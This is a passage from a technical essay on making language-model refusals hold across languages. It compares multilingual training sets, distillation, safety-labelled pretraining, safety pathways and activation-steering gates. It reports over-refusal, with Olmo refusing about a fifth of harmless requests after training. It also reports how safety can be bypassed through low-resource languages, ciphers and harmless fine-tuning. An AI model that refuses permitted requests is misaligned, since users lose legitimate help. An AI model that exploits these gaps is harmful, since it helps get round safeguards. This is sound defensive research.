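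The two models may have refused in different ways. After English-only training, the share of questions that the 8B model answered in the same language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question. If the 8B model switched to English before refusing, it could reuse the English refusals it was trained on.

The full mix also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the table doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. Training the 8B model on one language at a time gives a fairer comparison. The average unsafe rate across the 12 languages was 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. Training on one language helped with related ones. The unsafe rate in Polish was 3.9% after training on Czech and 33.0% after training on Latvian.

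All these models had gone through Meta's safety training before they lost their refusal direction. The English pairs may have restored refusals that the models had learned in other languages, which is easier than learning them for the first time.

The results for Olmo, whose developers kept only English web pages for pretraining, are less favourable. In the tests for *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests, but to 13.7% of their translations into up to 60 languages. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). A model's results in English therefore don't establish how safe it is in other languages.

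### Adding languages and formats

*How I Aligned Your Model* introduces MSafeTemp, a far larger training set in 44 languages. Its developers turned 2,000 English requests into templates and filled each one with harmful or harmless details, some of them specific to the culture of the target language. They also paraphrased the templates and placed some requests inside longer framings. The mix for supervised fine-tuning contains 408,816 safety examples, about half of them harmless requests with helpful answers. The safety examples make up 26.5% of the training signal, and general instructions make up the rest.

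*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and the model gave safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. That share may be enough for familiar input, but covering more kinds of input may take a larger one.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from MSafeTemp's training data, so results in those languages can show whether the training transfers to new ones. The table shows unsafe answers to translated requests before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

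| Model | Trained languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the others. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the English examples, so it can't show whether the other 43 languages were needed. No formats were held out, so it also can't show whether training on some formats helps with new ones.

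Olmo's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refused, rose from 2.7% to 19.8% after training, averaged over all test languages. The English rate stayed at about 10%, so an English test would have missed the increase. The true increase may be smaller, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the dataset's harmless labels and thought many of the remaining requests still looked harmful.

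Olmo's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data caused the drop, and their other experiments partly support this. When they trained five base models on the safety data alone, mathematics scores changed by less than a point in four of them. However, a base model also improves simply from learning to answer questions, which could hide some damage from the safety data.

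RefusEU has no harmless requests to balance its refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* also tested a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, using MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The model gave almost no unsafe answers, even in Thai, Bengali and Swahili, which RefusEU doesn't cover. The test had no harmless requests in the same languages, so this result could mean either that the safety training transferred very well or that the model refuses everything.

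More data isn't always better, either. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered preference examples worked as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Training on varied splits, described earlier, would extend the same approach to unusual tokenizations.

### When multilingual training makes a model less safe

A model can become less safe when it is trained to imitate a safe model's answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to imitate the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages. On the MultiJail benchmark, o1-mini had an unsafe rate of only 3.1%, but all three smaller models had higher unsafe rates after the training than before.

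| Model | Before | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, while those for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of a small LoRA correction gave nearly the same result, 19.8%.

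Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary answers, which are careful replies that discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. An automated judge classified 33% of o1-mini's answers this way. A small model may learn from them to discuss the subject without learning where the teacher would have stopped. Removing these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved Gemma's rate of unsafe answers.

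This supports their explanation. However, the filtered dataset was also much smaller, and less training might have done less damage whatever the answers contained. The study has no English-only run, so it doesn't show that mixing languages caused the harm. Filtering didn't protect general ability. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers, and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals only.

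Training had opposite effects on the two models in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. Training made its answers in both languages more coherent, but unsafe answers increased correspondingly. In Llama, the share of incoherent or irrelevant answers in Javanese halved, and safe answers replaced them. Qwen's result is what one would expect if training extends comprehension to a new language faster than it extends refusal.

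Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages weakened safety even though the training text contained nothing harmful. A team that adapts a model to a local language therefore needs to retest the model's refusals, including those in languages the team didn't fine-tune on.

### Putting safety examples into pretraining

Pretraining text contains nearly every kind of input that a model learns to understand, so safety examples placed there could cover many more of them than late fine-tuning does. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took web pages with the two worst harm ratings and turned them into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. Its model, SafeLM, learned from these dialogues alongside filtered and rewritten web text.

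Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that a model trained only on clean data can still combine harmless facts into harmful answers. They tested this in an invented medical world where drugs lead to good or bad outcomes. The model was allowed to describe a drug's side effects, since patients need to know them, but not to name a drug that would cause a given injury. The researchers removed every statement of the forbidden kind from the pretraining text. The model could still work out the forbidden answers, because it had seen side effects described and safe outcomes traced back to their causes.

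All the models in this world refused direct harmful requests after fine-tuning. They differed under an attack on the running model and after further training on harmless data.

| Pretraining method | Unsafe under attack | Unsafe after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove forbidden statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove them and add safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% |

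Removing every mention of a bad outcome also brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% for the model with safety labels.

The labels are short judgments inserted throughout the text. A small classifier marks each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, with a category of harm if it is unsafe. An unsafe passage is followed by a marker that ends the document, so the model learns to stop when its own writing turns harmful. Fine-tuning uses answers in the same format.

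Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with these labels. It resisted attacks better than SafeLM and an ordinary model, with little effect on general ability. But the developer has to run a classifier over the entire pretraining text and train the model from the beginning. False alarms from the classifier could also teach the model to stop during harmless answers.

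The fine-tuning data were in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would improve refusals in Tajik or in a cipher. A classifier that misses harm in such text would label the text safe, and the model would learn the same mistake.

### Strengthening what languages share

If a model already uses some of the same internal components to refuse requests in different languages, training could concentrate on those components. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three open models. For each language, they compared 802 harmful requests with 1,000 harmless ones and picked out neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They linked two such neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changed the second. They call the linked neurons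 a safety pathway, and the shared part is whatever a language's pathway has in common with the English one.

The researchers tested whether the pathways matter by replacing their activations with average values from harmless requests. This raised Qwen3 8B's rate of unsafe answers from 32.5% to 82.7%, while doing the same to random pathways gave a rate of 32.7%. Disabling only the shared part raised the rate to 91.7%. It is odd that disabling a part had a larger effect than disabling the whole, but both rates are far above the random control.

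The repair trains the model on harmful requests and refusals in English and their translations, but changes only parameters on the English pathway:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L)$$

The mask *m* is 1 for those parameters and 0 for the rest, so training adjusts between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model.

Miao and colleagues also derive when this should help another language. Let *g* with the subscript *E* be the gradient from the English examples on the shared parameters, and *g* with the subscript *L* the gradient from the other language's examples. If α is the weight of the other language in training, a small step changes that language's loss by about

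$$\Delta L_L \approx -\eta\,\big(g_E\cdot g_L + \alpha\,\lVert g_L\rVert^2\big)$$

The first term is the help that comes from English, and it can be negative. Suppose the English gradient is (1, −2) and the other language's gradient is (2, 2). Their dot product is −2, so English training alone would increase the other language's loss. The squared length of the second gradient is 8, so adding examples in that language with α = 0.5 brings the sum to −2 + 4 = 2, and the loss falls. English training therefore helps only if it pushes the parameters shared by the two pathways in a compatible direction.

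The results of training on high-resource data alone (here, English) fit this account. In Gemma 2 9B, English-only training provided most of the benefit, reducing unsafe answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the other languages reduced them to 2.3%. In Qwen3, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after training on all the languages. The study appears to have swapped two of its figures, so Qwen3's rate before training was either 15.2% or 22.8%, but English-only training didn't lower it in either case.

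Choosing the right parameters to update also mattered mainly for Qwen, where ordinary LoRA training left an unsafe rate of 24.9%, three times the rate with pathways. The two methods tied at 2.5% in Gemma and differed by one percentage point in Llama 3.1 8B. Updating few parameters protected general ability, and Qwen's multilingual mathematics scores rose slightly, from 34.1% to 35.3%.

Qwen also had the largest increase in over-refusal. Its refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while Gemma's and Llama's fell. Miao and colleagues consider the rates comparable to the original models', which is reasonable in absolute terms. But XSTest is in English, and their multilingual check used exam questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so the tests could have missed the kind of over-refusal that Olmo developed in other languages.

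The researchers tested transfer by leaving one language at a time out of Gemma's training. Unsafe answers on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average across five languages, though Bengali only improved from 13.0% to 7.3%. They ran this test only on Gemma, where training in English alone had already worked well. Qwen would have been a harder test. Languages with very little pretraining text may also share less with other languages. Ivanova found that geometric similarity between refusal directions didn't reliably predict whether a direction from one language would change refusals in another.

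### Recalibrating a finished model

Aziz and colleagues tried to repair low harmfulness scores without training the language model further. They used a small gate that decides, in four steps, when to correct a request's score.

**Finding what to measure.** At one layer, the researchers compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages. They combine these into a matrix *B* with ten columns, which reduces the thousands of activations *h* for a request to ten numbers:

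$$z = B^{\top}h$$

Ten numbers preserve more of the differences between languages than a single direction would.

A logistic regression classifier turns *z* into a score *g*. It is trained on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each kind from the target language.

**Setting the threshold.** They choose the threshold τ that best separates harmful from harmless training examples.

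**Steering the answer.** When a request arrives, the gate changes the activations along the overall harmfulness direction *v*:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } g(z) > \tau \\ h - (h\cdot v)\,v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The strength λ is the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless scores. If these quartiles are 6.3 and 0.3, λ is 6. In the earlier toy example, unfamiliar harmful requests scored 2.6 on average, below the refusal threshold of 3.3. The gate would raise that score to 8.6 by adding λ. It sets the score to zero for requests it classifies as harmless.

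The table shows average refusal rates for three models in six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also adjust activations, and the researchers gave them the same data as the gate.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
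| Gate, with 32 + 32 local examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

With CAST, the models refused more harmful requests, but they also refused so many harmless ones that their selectivity fell slightly below that of the unmodified models. The gate raised selectivity about 20 points above the unmodified models' level, but the result is still far below the 87 points that those models reach in high-resource languages.

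The row without local examples tests the gate on languages absent from its training data. Selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama, a drop that a developer would have missed without the local check. With 64 local examples, Llama reached 41.5.

Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped a classifier recognise harmful requests in others. Gemma's classifier had an average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.912 in the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 in other languages. Llama's classifier scored 0.804 and 0.628. These scores don't measure whether the model then refuses the requests.

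The gate adds only 0.7% to 2.2% to response time. But it needs access to the model's activations and can only work with distinctions the model already makes. For a severely under-trained token or an unreadable cipher, there may be no such distinction to recalibrate.

### Three methods on the same model

The researchers behind MSafeTemp, shared pathways and the gate all tested Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results before and after each method.

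| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | Mathematics: 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Shared pathways | 31.9% → 5.0% | 6.4% → 4.0% | Multilingual mathematics: 40.7% → 40.9% |
| Few-shot gate | 67.5% → 52.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | Multilingual knowledge: 30.9% → 30.9% |

The rows can't be ranked directly because the languages and requests differ, and because the first column counts unsafe answers for the first two methods but every answer without a refusal for the gate. Even for a single model, the starting rates range from 15.9% to 67.5%. Still, the gate left about half of the harmful requests unrefused, though its drawbacks are small. MSafeTemp damaged general ability the most. Shared pathways had the best balance on these tests, but they require translated refusals in every language and a search for the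 pathways.

### Why the remaining types stay uncertain

If a developer finds that a model fails in Swahili, adds Swahili refusals to its training and sees the failures disappear, the developer knows that the model can learn to refuse in Swahili but knows much less about how it will behave in Tajik. Developers tend to add the types of input where someone has already reported a failure, so the types still missing from training are largely ones that nobody has tested.

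Held-out types of input provide better evidence, but only about similar types. Suppose a developer draws 16 languages at random from a large number left out of training, and the model handles all 16 safely. By the calculation used earlier for groups of tokens, up to 17% of the left-out languages could still be unsafe at 95% confidence. In practice, held-out languages aren't chosen at random. Each needs a translator and a judge that can read the answers, which favours languages with plenty of text. Testing more languages also wouldn't show how often the model fails on ciphers, because the draw included only languages.

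Types of input also combine, so 44 languages, ten formats and three ways of splitting the text make 1,320 combinations, and 300 requests for each would require 396,000 answers. A model that refuses harmful requests in English and in Bangla script may still miss them in Bangla written with Latin letters. People can also invent new formats, so the list can never be complete. Each addition can worsen how the model handles earlier types, as with Olmo's over-refusal, so the developer has to test those types again.

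Teaching general rules, as OpenAI does with deliberative alignment, might reduce the need for examples of every type, but how far those rules generalize also needs testing. A more convincing experiment would leave whole families of input, such as all code or all ciphers, out of training and predict the refusal rate for each family before measuring it. The predictions could be based on the harmfulness score or on the agreement between gradients that Miao and colleagues derived. If they were repeatedly correct for families that weren't used to choose the method, developers would have some basis for judging a new kind of input before training on it.
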